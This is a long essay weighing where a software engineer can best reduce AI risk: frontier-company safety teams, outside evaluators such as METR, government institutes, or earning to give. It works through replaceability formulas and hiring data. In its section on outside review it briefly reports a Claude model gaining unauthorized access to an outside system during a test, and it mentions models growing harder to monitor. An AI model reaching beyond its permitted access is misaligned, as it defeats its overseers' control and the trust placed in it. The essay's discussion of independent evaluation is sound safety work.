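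Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and Common Dreams quotes a Wall Street Journal report that he found its efforts earnest. He left because he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would force it to do so later. He was also alarmed that models were getting harder to monitor. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

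Coxon's public accusation that neither company acts responsibly sounds harsher than his interviews. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. Both statements can be true if no company can take the responsible course alone. Coxon suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI first agree to restrict recursive self-improvement, after which international agreements could follow. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on research on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

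Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about a week and a half before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, published on 11 September, agrees with Coxon about the danger and blames competition for pushing every frontier company to invest too little in safety. But he chose a specific outside job, at METR. He thinks people could build the technical means to control the pace of AI progress, but that political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to hold back. He doubts the political will can appear while the public can't see what is happening at the frontier, where a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside ever knowing. At METR he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

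Coxon's reasons are mainly reasons to stop doing capabilities work. They offer little guidance on where an engineer should go next, and they apply less clearly to someone who protects model weights. Benton's decision is more informative for an engineer choosing between safety jobs, because Anthropic lost a safety researcher when he left. He had to believe he could do more at an evaluator than on his old team.

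Coxon's resignation is also relevant to Rogero's doubts about whistleblowing. Coxon was new to the company, yet he reached a huge audience, and two senior colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported him while still employed there. Nolan reports that Marks wrote that employees' concern increases with seniority. But Coxon was mostly describing what people in the industry believe, which didn't require secret documents. Someone warning about a particular unreleased model would need much better access, and Rogero may well be right about who would have it.

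### What outsiders can do

One good example supports Benton's argument about visibility. In August 2026 Anthropic was assembling material to share with METR when it found that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a test in January. The company had already disclosed three such incidents but had missed this one. Gonzales reports that it then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The prospect of outside review led to the discovery before any reviewer had reported a finding. But Anthropic did the search itself and chose to publish the result, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen at a company with something to hide.

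An outside organisation can also choose its questions without considering a product. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, does not lobby or take positions on AI policy. Its *Support us* gives the example of a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the law would cover and point out that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold. A frontier company could do the same calculation, but lawmakers would have reason to distrust its answer.

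Rogero considers policy and technical governance the most urgent and neglected areas. Technical governance includes working out how to check that companies or countries are keeping an agreement. He wants people to have concrete proposals ready for when a crisis makes them politically possible. He recommends government institutes, the research organisation RAND, the AI Futures Project and others, including the institute that hosts his essay. For people who already have machine learning skills, he suggests METR, Redwood Research and several other research groups.

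Some of this work depends on software. Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report safety incidents and near misses, and let independent assessors verify that they meet minimum safety standards. Somebody has to write those standards and build tests for them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards to set safety benchmarks for AI companies. METR tells applicants in *Platform Engineer Intern* that people often mention METR as the obvious candidate to verify a conditional agreement to pause.

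Outside organisations are also small, so one engineer can affect a larger part of the work. METR had about 30 people when it advertised the platform job in *Senior Software Engineer*, while Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. An engineer may have even more influence at a new government institute. *Jay Bailey's Shortform* compares a safety team at Google DeepMind with the new Australian AI safety institute. Bailey expected to choose the institute, once he had security clearance, and try to direct its research towards extinction risk. He points out that, to be worth choosing, the DeepMind job would have to reduce that risk by more than his best alternative would.

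### What the engineers there build

METR's software engineers build the tasks that test a model and the platform that runs them. Another advert for its *Senior Software Engineer* role lists building suites of tasks in a standard format and automating checks on their quality. Engineers write the agent software too, because a poor agent can make a model look less capable than it is. They also build data workflows so that METR can reproduce the results it reports.

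In METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role, an employee connects a new model to METR's agents, runs it and carefully checks the results. They may then write up the conclusions for a regulator, a risk report or the document a company publishes with a new model. The role suits an engineer who likes to explain results as well as produce them. Someone who prefers infrastructure would fit better on the platform team, which supports nearly everything METR does and was preparing in 2026 for industry-wide risk assessments.

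Engineers at government institutes often build similar software, such as Inspect at the AI Security Institute, but the results go to officials. Nonprofits also do some work for governments. For example, METR and Transluce both help the European AI Office.

### Access, money and borrowed credibility

Outsiders usually see less of a company's work than its employees do. Someone about to join a frontier company's safety team wrote in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* that they expected to learn how people there design and release models, including the internal politics, and so to make better predictions. An evaluator may test a finished model without learning how the company trained it or which warnings managers ignored. Public assessments also rely on limited information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its Summer 2026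 safety index. Gonzales notes that the index used only evidence available by 3 June, so it missed OpenAI's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July.

Jobs outside the frontier companies often pay less, and pay may influence engineers who think they don't care about money. While applying to Google DeepMind, Bailey promised to donate everything he would earn there above the salary of a less lucrative job. He immediately became much less interested in the job at DeepMind, although he had no offer yet and already lived well below his means. One reader thought he might just dread giving away large sums. Another argued that the donations could support outside projects, which might favor DeepMind if the two jobs were otherwise about equally useful.

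Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations, and says that it cannot accept them from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But the companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for a model's use, and it uses these in its research. The tokens are worth money, and a company can stop supplying them. METR also tells candidates in its *Security Engineer* advert that its mission requires a high degree of trust from the companies, governments and the public. An evaluator that needs the companies' trust could become reluctant to publish something that embarrasses them, even if nobody asks it to hold back. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing such conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments.

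A more serious objection is that outside evaluators can make a company look safer than it is. If a company mentions that an independent group tested its model, readers may assume that the group approved it. METR rejected that interpretation of its own early work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which says that nobody should consider METR to have audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Those tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did them under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It aimed to develop methods that a government, a company's own team or another evaluator could later use.

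METR's reply largely concedes the objection for those early tests, since any reassurance the public took from them was unearned. It defends the work only if the pilots led to something stronger, which they have to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. But cooperation has so far been mostly voluntary, and a company that expects a bad result could refuse. An engineer at an evaluator would then have no way to run even excellent tests on that company's unreleased models unless a law required it to take part.

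## The case for keeping an ordinary software job

Outside organisations need money as well as staff, and some, including METR, cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. An engineer at a bank or an online shop does not have this conflict, and might help METR more by paying part of someone's salary than by applying to work there. Taking or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate part of the income is called earning to give. An ordinary job can also prepare the engineer for a later move into AI safety.

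### When money can replace an engineer

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) worked out the logic in a set of rough notes. Suppose an engineer creates value *V* by working on a project. They could leave for a job that pays *S* and give the salary to the project, which could then hire someone else, Alice. She would create value *V′* and wants a salary of *S′* to leave her present job. The donation pays for *S*/*S′* of an Alice, so leaving does more good if

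*V′* × *S* / *S′* > *V*, or equivalently *V′* / *S′* > *V* / *S*.

The engineer should earn and donate if Alice has the comparative advantage in the project, meaning that she would do more good there than the engineer would for each dollar they could earn elsewhere. The model leaves out living costs, on the assumption that they are the same in either job.

Suppose a nonprofit would pay an engineer $300,000 a year, and the engineer could donate $100,000 a year by staying in an ordinary job. If they stay, the nonprofit has both the unspent salary and the donation, enough to hire one and a third people at the same pay. Donating does more good if a replacement would be more than three quarters as productive as the engineer. But if nobody suitable applies, the money goes unspent.

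Christiano finds it easier to think about an organisation's marginal hire, the next person it would take on if it could pay a little more, than about whether it is short of funds or talent. If that person would do the job well for a modest salary, a donation is useful, but if they would be a poor substitute for the engineer or demand a very high wage, the engineer should probably take the job.

A popular argument for earning to give holds only if the donor differs in some way from the researchers they would fund. A talented young person might make $20 million over a career in finance or technology, which looks like enough to employ several researchers for life. But equally talented researchers could make as much, so hiring them away would be expensive. The donor would still get a bargain if, for example, the donor's skills were useless to the project, or the researcher loved the work and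 accepted less money for it.

Most skills are useless to any particular project, which is a reason to earn money and donate it instead of working on the project directly. But people who care about a project work harder and more flexibly, in ways that an employer can't easily monitor or buy. Christiano concluded that direct work was usually better, except for people particularly suited to a lucrative career. Software engineers have less reason than most to claim that exception, because organisations that evaluate AI systems need the same cloud and security skills that banks do.

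### What employers say a hire is worth

80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) had 37 respondents. Most led organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and a few worked at AI companies. The survey asked how much money they would need to receive to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, if that person couldn't work for anyone else during that time either.

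The median answer was $450,000 for a junior hire, up from $250,000 a year earlier, and $3 million for a senior hire, up from $1 million. A few very large answers raised the averages to about $1 million and $7.4 million. Taken literally, the junior median means someone would have to donate $150,000 a year to match the value of staying in such a job.

80,000 Hours itself advises against taking the numbers literally. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), it explains that most respondents probably thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. An organisation that raises money easily may also name a high price because it has little use for another donation. And a recent hire has already been through selection and training, which take up a lot of managers' time, while a new applicant has not.

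The same survey gives engineers a more specific reason for caution. Asked to choose up to six kinds of talent their organisation would need over the next five years, 20 respondents chose operations and only four chose software development. 80,000 Hours suspected that the movement already had plenty of programmers.

A newer survey measures the value of hiring the first-choice applicant over the second separately from the value of filling the job at all. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people from effective altruism organisations said how much money they would need to accept their second-choice applicant instead of their first. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. The averages for leaving the post empty were $272,222 and $1.45 million.

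An engineer who can donate $50,000 a year would cover the average gap between two junior applicants in under two years, but would need about nine years to cover the gap for a senior post. If the senior post would otherwise stay empty, it would take 29 years. Earning to give therefore looks reasonable for someone who would narrowly beat another junior applicant, and poor for a senior engineer whom the employer can't replace. These figures are rough because the respondents mostly worked in community building, several found the questions too difficult, and their answers typically differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

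Small differences in ability can matter more than they seem to, because every employee takes up a manager's time. In an example from 80,000 Hours, that time costs $100,000 a year, so someone who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but few with the qualities employers want, so the best candidate is often much better than the next.

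### What engineers earn, and could give

In 2022, 80,000 Hours judged that software engineers would probably do more good by working directly on a problem than by donating, even if they earned seven figures. It reasoned that many organisations had budgets of tens of millions of dollars, and a good engineer could make all of that spending more effective. It cited Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had argued that a systems researcher could easily make the company at least 10% more efficient. On a budget of $50 million, that would be worth $5 million a year, far more than most engineers could donate. But greater efficiency at a frontier company also speeds up capabilities work, so the example is less convincing for an engineer who wants to reduce risk.

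The case for donating also depends on how much more an ordinary job pays. Among recent adverts, the ranges for engineers were:

| Employer | Type | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (inference and safeguards posts) | Frontier AI company | $300,000 to $485,000 |
| METR | Nonprofit evaluator | about $286,000 to $429,000, no equity |
| Survival and Flourishing Corp | Organiser of grants to reduce AI risk | $250,000 to $350,000 |
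| AI Security Institute | UK government institute | mostly £65,000 to £145,000 |

The third range comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). 80,000 Hours put starting pay at Google in 2022 at around $180,000, including stock and bonuses, and said that successful engineers could earn over $500,000 after a few years. Many American engineers could therefore move to a well-funded nonprofit without losing much income, so they would have little extra to donate if they stayed. They could lose far more by moving to the British institute. But a donation is a poor substitute for an engineer there, because a private donor can't easily pay for another civil servant.

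An engineer who had worked at Google for more than ten years defended staying in a reply to 80,000 Hours. He guessed that a top performer at a large technology company had a 40–60% chance of being able to donate over $1 million a year in the last ten years of their career, and about a 70% chance of retiring at 50 and then working for good causes for little or no pay. He gave an early-stage altruistic start-up only a 20% chance of surviving five years and being effective. He estimated that leaving to join one and returning two years later would cost about $2 million in lifetime earnings.

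He based these numbers on intuition. They also put most of the money late in the career. A donation in 2045 can't prevent an AI catastrophe in 2030, though the delay might suit someone who supports global health charities.

### The funding picture in 2026

The 13 funders in Manifund's table expected to give roughly $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Some of these figures are guesses, and the totals count some grants twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total, at about $1 billion, up from $409 million in 2025.

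Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that the field was short of people who could find and assess projects. He expected one new grantmaker at the organisation to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

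The writer Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organisations, including METR, that could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good group may still lack money because it wants a wider range of funders, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at its latest request. He also said money from other sources was scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving. An engineer who knows a small group well can sometimes donate the money it lacks without waiting for a grantmaker. But METR is also short of staff, which money can't quickly fix. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026) that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two each quarter.

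Anthropic's share listing in November may soon make an ordinary engineer's donation much less important. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half its staff take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. The price had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

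Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. But if 1% of the employees' own pledges went to AI safety, that would be $230 million, as much as 4,600 engineers would give in a year at $50,000 each.

Much of the money can't be donated yet, though. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Donated shares can then sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. Some recipients will refuse the money altogether. Besides METR, the Astralis Foundation, which expected to direct about $100 million in 2026, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. An engineer in an ordinary job can do the most good as a donor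 by giving soon, and to groups that need to stay independent of the companies.

### Building skills before moving

An engineer can also stay in an ordinary job to build career capital. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a short course or fellowship to be ready for jobs outside technical AI research. Respondents also recommended start-ups as a place to gain engineering experience and learn to move fast.

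BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, found that they wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. For an engineer, that includes making good design decisions about complex systems. But a few impressive projects could demonstrate this as well as years of employment. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2022 that someone who could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a bug in one, with a few weeks' work could probably apply to leading AI safety teams straight away. For those who need more experience, it recommended working on distributed systems, numerical systems and security.

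Building savings is another reason to wait, because savings make it easier to retrain, take a lower salary or resign from a bad employer. Grants can now cover some of these costs. BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work, offers up to $200,000 to people moving into the field full-time, and Manifund reports that decisions take 12 days on average.

Whether waiting pays depends heavily on how much time remains. Suppose an engineer's work can affect the outcome for another *T* years, and waiting *w* years would make them *k* times as productive. Waiting does more good if *k*(*T* − *w*) > *T*, or

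*k* > *T* / (*T* − *w*).

If 20 years remain, a two-year wait has to make the engineer 11% more productive to make up for the lost time. If five years remain, it has to make them 67% more productive, and if three remain, three times as productive. The formula gives every year equal weight. Work done just before advanced AI arrives may matter more, which would favour some preparation, but people who join early can also train those who come later. The median respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey valued one good hire now as much as two equally able ones in two years, although 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about that result too.

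Todd's advice from May 2026 covers a similar range, with three scenarios that run from artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He took seriously the possibility that AI would soon automate AI research, and cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance of this by the end of 2028. An engineer who begins a two-year wait in December 2026 would finish it around then.

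Still, Qureshi reports that Todd doesn't think everyone should plan around the shortest forecast, because a new graduate has much less influence today than a senior official. By the same reasoning, a graduate might triple their usefulness in two years, but an engineer with a decade of experience probably won't. Todd thinks many people can move into the field within months. He suggests asking target employers what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate.

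### Whether the plan survives

A common objection to both plans is that people who intend to donate or switch later often don't. Good figures on how many software engineers follow through are hard to find, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by Pollard, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects people with AI wealth to give more urgently. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but Canelakes notes that, according to the company's filing, the pledges are revocable and not legally binding.

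Executives with billions are a poor guide to salaried engineers, whose plans can fail for more ordinary reasons. A family gets used to a high income, or a promotion means the engineer would give up more pay by leaving. Donating can also make an engineer less motivated to change jobs. The Google engineer who defended staying called the good feeling from his annual donation "intoxicating" and a trap. The feeling returned every year, and an altruistic start-up would have to compete with it.

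An engineer can test a plan to donate by giving part of this year's salary. A plan to switch is harder to test, because it depends on a decision that is always easy to put off. Applying for a few jobs now is an easy way to check whether more preparation is necessary. 80,000 Hours put the success rate of such applications below 10% in 2019, but it had also met people who nearly didn't apply because they thought they had no chance, and then got the job.

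## How much of the work would happen without this engineer

The difference an engineer makes by taking a job depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work about as well. Replaceability reduces the good an engineer can claim from a safety job, and people also use it to excuse taking harmful jobs.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* retells the standard example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and performed many of the same operations. The surgeon's counterfactual value is the number of patients who would have died without that surgeon, which is probably fewer than 100.

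### Working out the difference

Let *a* be the value of the engineer's work in a post, *b* the value of the next candidate's work there, and *p* the chance that the employer would fill the post anyway. Without the engineer, the employer can expect *pb*, so it gains

*a* − *pb*.

If *a* is 1 and the next candidate would be 80% as productive, *b* is 0.8. An employer with a 70% chance of filling the post anyway gains 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 by hiring the engineer. If the chance is only 20%, the gain is 0.84, so the same work is worth almost twice as much to an employer that struggles to hire.

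Often the employer would find someone else, but only after a delay. *p* can then stand for the share of the engineer's time in the job that a replacement would have covered. If the engineer would stay for two years and the employer would need eight months to find someone else, the replacement would cover 16 of the 24 months. The gain is 1 − (16/24) × 0.8, or about 0.47.

The next candidate also goes on to do something else. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The runner-up is now free to join another charity, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled, and that person can improve on the staff of a third. Let *d* be the value the displaced candidate adds in their new job, compared with what would have happened there without them. The engineer displaces them only if they would have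 got the post, so the total gain is

*a* − *pb* + *pd*.

With *d* = 0.3, the totals are 0.65 for the easy-to-fill post and 0.90 for the other, a smaller gap than before. If *d* is as large as *b*, the two terms cancel and the engineer can claim the full value of the work, even if the employer could easily have hired someone else. This happens only if the runner-up finds an equally useful job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

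If the jobs are equally important, the total gain from a chain of such moves is the engineer's output minus that of the weakest developer, who no longer gets any of the jobs. Suppose the developers at the three charities would produce 1, 0.8 and 0.6 with the engineer in the field, and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 without. Each charity gains 0.2, for a total of 0.6, which is 1 minus 0.4. In practice, the first runner-up may leave the field. A runner-up who goes to a bank adds nothing to AI safety, and one who joins a frontier AI company's product team may make *d* negative.

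The engineer has to make the same estimate for each job open to them, since accepting one means declining the others.

### When the work does harm

The same sum applies to harmful work. Suppose an engineer thinks a job in capabilities work would do 1 unit of harm. With *a* = −1, *b* = −0.8 and *p* = 0.7, taking the job still makes things worse by 0.44 units. The chance that someone else would do the work anyway offsets a little over half of the harm. It would offset all of the harm only if the company were certain to hire someone else and that person would do just as much damage.

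The candidate displaced from a capabilities job at one frontier company may well take a similar job at another, which adds to the harm. With *d* = −0.3, the total falls to −0.65. This weakens the "better me than someone else" argument that Rogero rejected, though the argument could still hold for an engineer who would do the job more safely than the runner-up.

80,000 Hours adds that many moral theories reject the excuse that someone else would do the harmful work anyway. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so. People who judge only by consequences also have to consider that harmful work can damage their character and reputation, or encourage others to do it too.

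### Why 80,000 Hours apologised

Replaceability was one of the main ideas 80,000 Hours presented when it started in 2012. By 2015, the organization had seen people misuse the idea in two ways. Some planned to take potentially harmful jobs to donate or build skills, and ignored the harm because someone else would have done it. Others assumed they would achieve little at a high-impact nonprofit because it could easily hire another person.

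Both groups treated a discount of unknown size as if it were nearly 100%. 80,000 Hours pointed out that even if someone's true impact is half of what it seems, a large benefit or harm is still large. It also gave reasons to expect a smaller discount than people assumed. The employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, which means a lower *p* in the formula. The person who gets the offer is the employer's top candidate and may be much better than the next, which means a lower *b*. The displaced candidate can also do good elsewhere, which means a positive *d*.

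80,000 Hours admitted it had sometimes suggested that people's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It had also been slow to correct the mistake after learning of it. It apologised because it feared it had discouraged some people from working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

80,000 Hours kept the underlying argument, noting that someone's true impact can even be negative if the person they displaced would have done the job better. But it came to think that the typical size of the effect is highly uncertain. It advised people either to investigate the particular job or to rely on factors that are easier to judge, such as the importance of the organisation's work, their own fit for the post and the career capital they would gain.

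### Employers that hire everyone above a bar

The formula assumes that the employer has one post to fill. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, objects that many firms don't work like this. For example, he says the trading firm Jane Street hires as many qualified people as it can find. If one more qualified person joins such a firm, nobody loses a place, so *p* is zero and the new employee is responsible for everything they add, good or bad.

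For other employers, Kuhn uses the textbook model of supply and demand. One more person looking for work pushes pay down slightly, so firms hire a little more and a few other people leave the market. In this model, the number of people in work rises by

*e*<sub>d</sub> / (*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>),

where *e*<sub>d</sub> measures how strongly firms' hiring responds to pay and *e*<sub>s</sub> how strongly the number of willing workers does. If hiring is twice as responsive, each new entrant adds two thirds of a worker. In a reply to Kuhn, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8. If all workers are equally good, that corresponds to a *p* of anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The range is too wide to settle a particular decision, but it does exclude the claim that individuals make no difference.

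In another reply, Paul Christiano doubted that hiring above a bar makes people completely irreplaceable, because firms also decide where to set the bar. They gradually raise it as more people enter an industry and each adds less, and lower it again when people leave. So someone who joins today may displace someone who applies in two years. Christiano expected the result to be much closer to the supply and demand model than to Kuhn's limiting case.

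Frontier AI companies have grown so fast that they probably resemble Kuhn's example more than a hospital with one vacancy for a surgeon. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* quoted figures showing that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. A company growing that fast is adding jobs as well as filling vacancies, so it might have hired both the engineer and the person who would otherwise have taken the job. This makes it harder to excuse a capabilities job on the grounds that someone else would do it.

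Safety teams can face tighter limits on hiring. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that some larger organisations could clearly have used more staff but had a fixed headcount. If a team has only one approved post, hiring one engineer does shut out another.

### Colleagues with different priorities

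A displaced candidate makes up for some of the loss only if they go on to do something the engineer also values. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that this becomes less likely with each step down the chain, because the people further along are, on average, less altruistic and less likely to care about the same problem. If only 10% of a community shares the engineer's main priority, the work at the far end of a long chain might count for about a tenth as much as it otherwise would. In the earlier example, multiplying *d* by 0.1 reduces the total for the easily filled post from 0.65 to about 0.46.

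A reader of the essay objected that the discount should be smaller for the first person displaced, because someone who applied for a job on a particular problem probably has a second choice that also addresses it. The writer accepted that this might be true of the next job in the chain. A little evidence from AI safety supports the reader, since MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field. But MATS is unusually prestigious, and an experienced cloud engineer has many more offers from ordinary companies than a young safety researcher.

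Priorities also affect what people do in the job. Suppose an engineer who fears loss of control joins a monitoring team whose other applicants come from fraud prevention. The runner-up might be 80% as productive overall but do only 40% as much about loss of control, because they would spend their spare time on payment abuse. Measured by the risk this engineer cares about, *b* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the employer's gain with *p* at 0.7 rises from 0.44 to 0.72. This depends on the job leaving some room for choice, because the runner-up would do the same work if managers assigned every task.

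At a nonprofit where every applicant has the same concern, the engineer has less opportunity to shift the work, but the runner-up is more likely to continue on the same problem elsewhere. An engineer can still add something there by proposing work that nobody else would have thought of. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests this to civil servants, and it describes some other situations in which a job might go undone:

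- The job needs a rare skill.
- It comes up in an emergency, and only someone who already has security clearance can start in time.
- Most people find it unattractive because of the pay, the location or the personal risk.

The essay warns against taking an unpopular job without understanding why nobody wants it, since the reason may be that it makes people ill.

Software tools are a difficult case. In a discussion of the essay, a reader argued that a programmer who automates other people's work has a large counterfactual impact because those people can then do more. The author replied that this is true only if the job would have stayed empty or the next candidate wouldn't have thought of automating the work. An engineer who maintains an evaluation platform may save forty researchers one day each per week. But if the runner-up would have saved them four fifths of that time, hiring this engineer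 saves only eight more days of research time a week.

### What the hiring data suggest

A job can be hard to fill, and *p* therefore low, even when very many people apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of about three years of hiring material, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many of them also tend to take fewer people than they have room for. Generalist jobs in areas such as operations seem to fit the pattern described earlier, with many applicants but almost none whom employers consider good enough.

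The review also gives a reason to doubt employers' judgement. Programmes with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance. Some rejected applicants would probably have done well. But *p* depends on whom the employer would actually hire, so a good runner-up underrated by the employer doesn't make the engineer more replaceable.

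*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in other work, such as policy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical workforce grew by about 21% a year. The author listed 70 technical organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess at the size of each.

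Readers found several signs that the count was too low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 the author had counted. Another noticed that the author had raised the estimates for earlier years, and calculated that the true current total might be 50–100% higher, which would mean perhaps 900 to 1,200 technical people in 2025. The author attributed part of the revision to a change of method. The count also leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time, which would include many engineers who run shared systems at frontier companies.

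*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the entire field in 2025. The field's size therefore doesn't show how many people are competing to join it, and with so many candidates, both *p* and *b* are probably high for a junior research post. A post running cloud infrastructure may be different, because fellowships mostly select people for research skills.

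According to MATS, organisations are mainly short of senior people. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations look for recruits who need little supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. An experienced engineer from outside the field may need less technical supervision than a recent graduate but will usually lack such a recommendation.

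MATS distinguishes researchers at frontier companies, who test new safety ideas, from the engineers who put those ideas into production without making the model worse at other things. The production jobs require senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. But companies tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, because they know the systems. An outsider should therefore assume a fairly high *p* for these jobs.

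That changes who the displaced candidate is. If the company would otherwise have moved one of its product or training engineers to the safety team, hiring an outsider keeps that person in product or training work, and *d* may be negative. Anthropic, for example, has transferred researchers from capabilities to safety. An engineer with this kind of offer should find out whether the post adds to the safety team or replaces an internal transfer.

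There is less evidence of a shortage of general software engineers. The employers Barnes surveyed in 2025 had the most trouble finding potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. Software engineers were not on the list, and few respondents to 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey asked for them. Employers may still need engineers even if they don't find them especially hard to hire. In MATS's 2024 employer interviews, technical organisations with fewer than ten staff ranked machine learning engineers second among their needs, behind researchers who can run experiments quickly.

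Security is the clearest exception. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and very few programmes train people for this work. A good security engineer probably has a lower *p* and lower *b* than an equally good web developer.

### Whether AI could do the work instead

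Kuhn assumed an extreme shortage of technical talent, which AI may be ending. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, but models can now do much of the work that used to fill an engineer's day.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI models' capabilities for METR using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually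 matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

An employer that fails to hire may therefore not lose all of the work, because its present staff can direct more AI agents. Let *f* be the value of what they would get done in this way if the post stayed empty. The employer's gain becomes

*a* − *pb* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

For the hard-to-fill post, with *p* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, the gain falls from 0.84 to 0.44 if agents could do half of the work (*f* = 0.5). The easily filled post has the same gain when agents could do none of the work. An engineer who looks only at how hard a company finds it to recruit could therefore overestimate their own value by almost a factor of two.

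The size of *f* depends on how much human attention the agents need. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The 88% covers everything from a short instruction to a day of work, so we can't tell how much engineering time the changes still take. But the figure does suggest that a team with no engineers to spare couldn't simply hand a vacant post to its agents.

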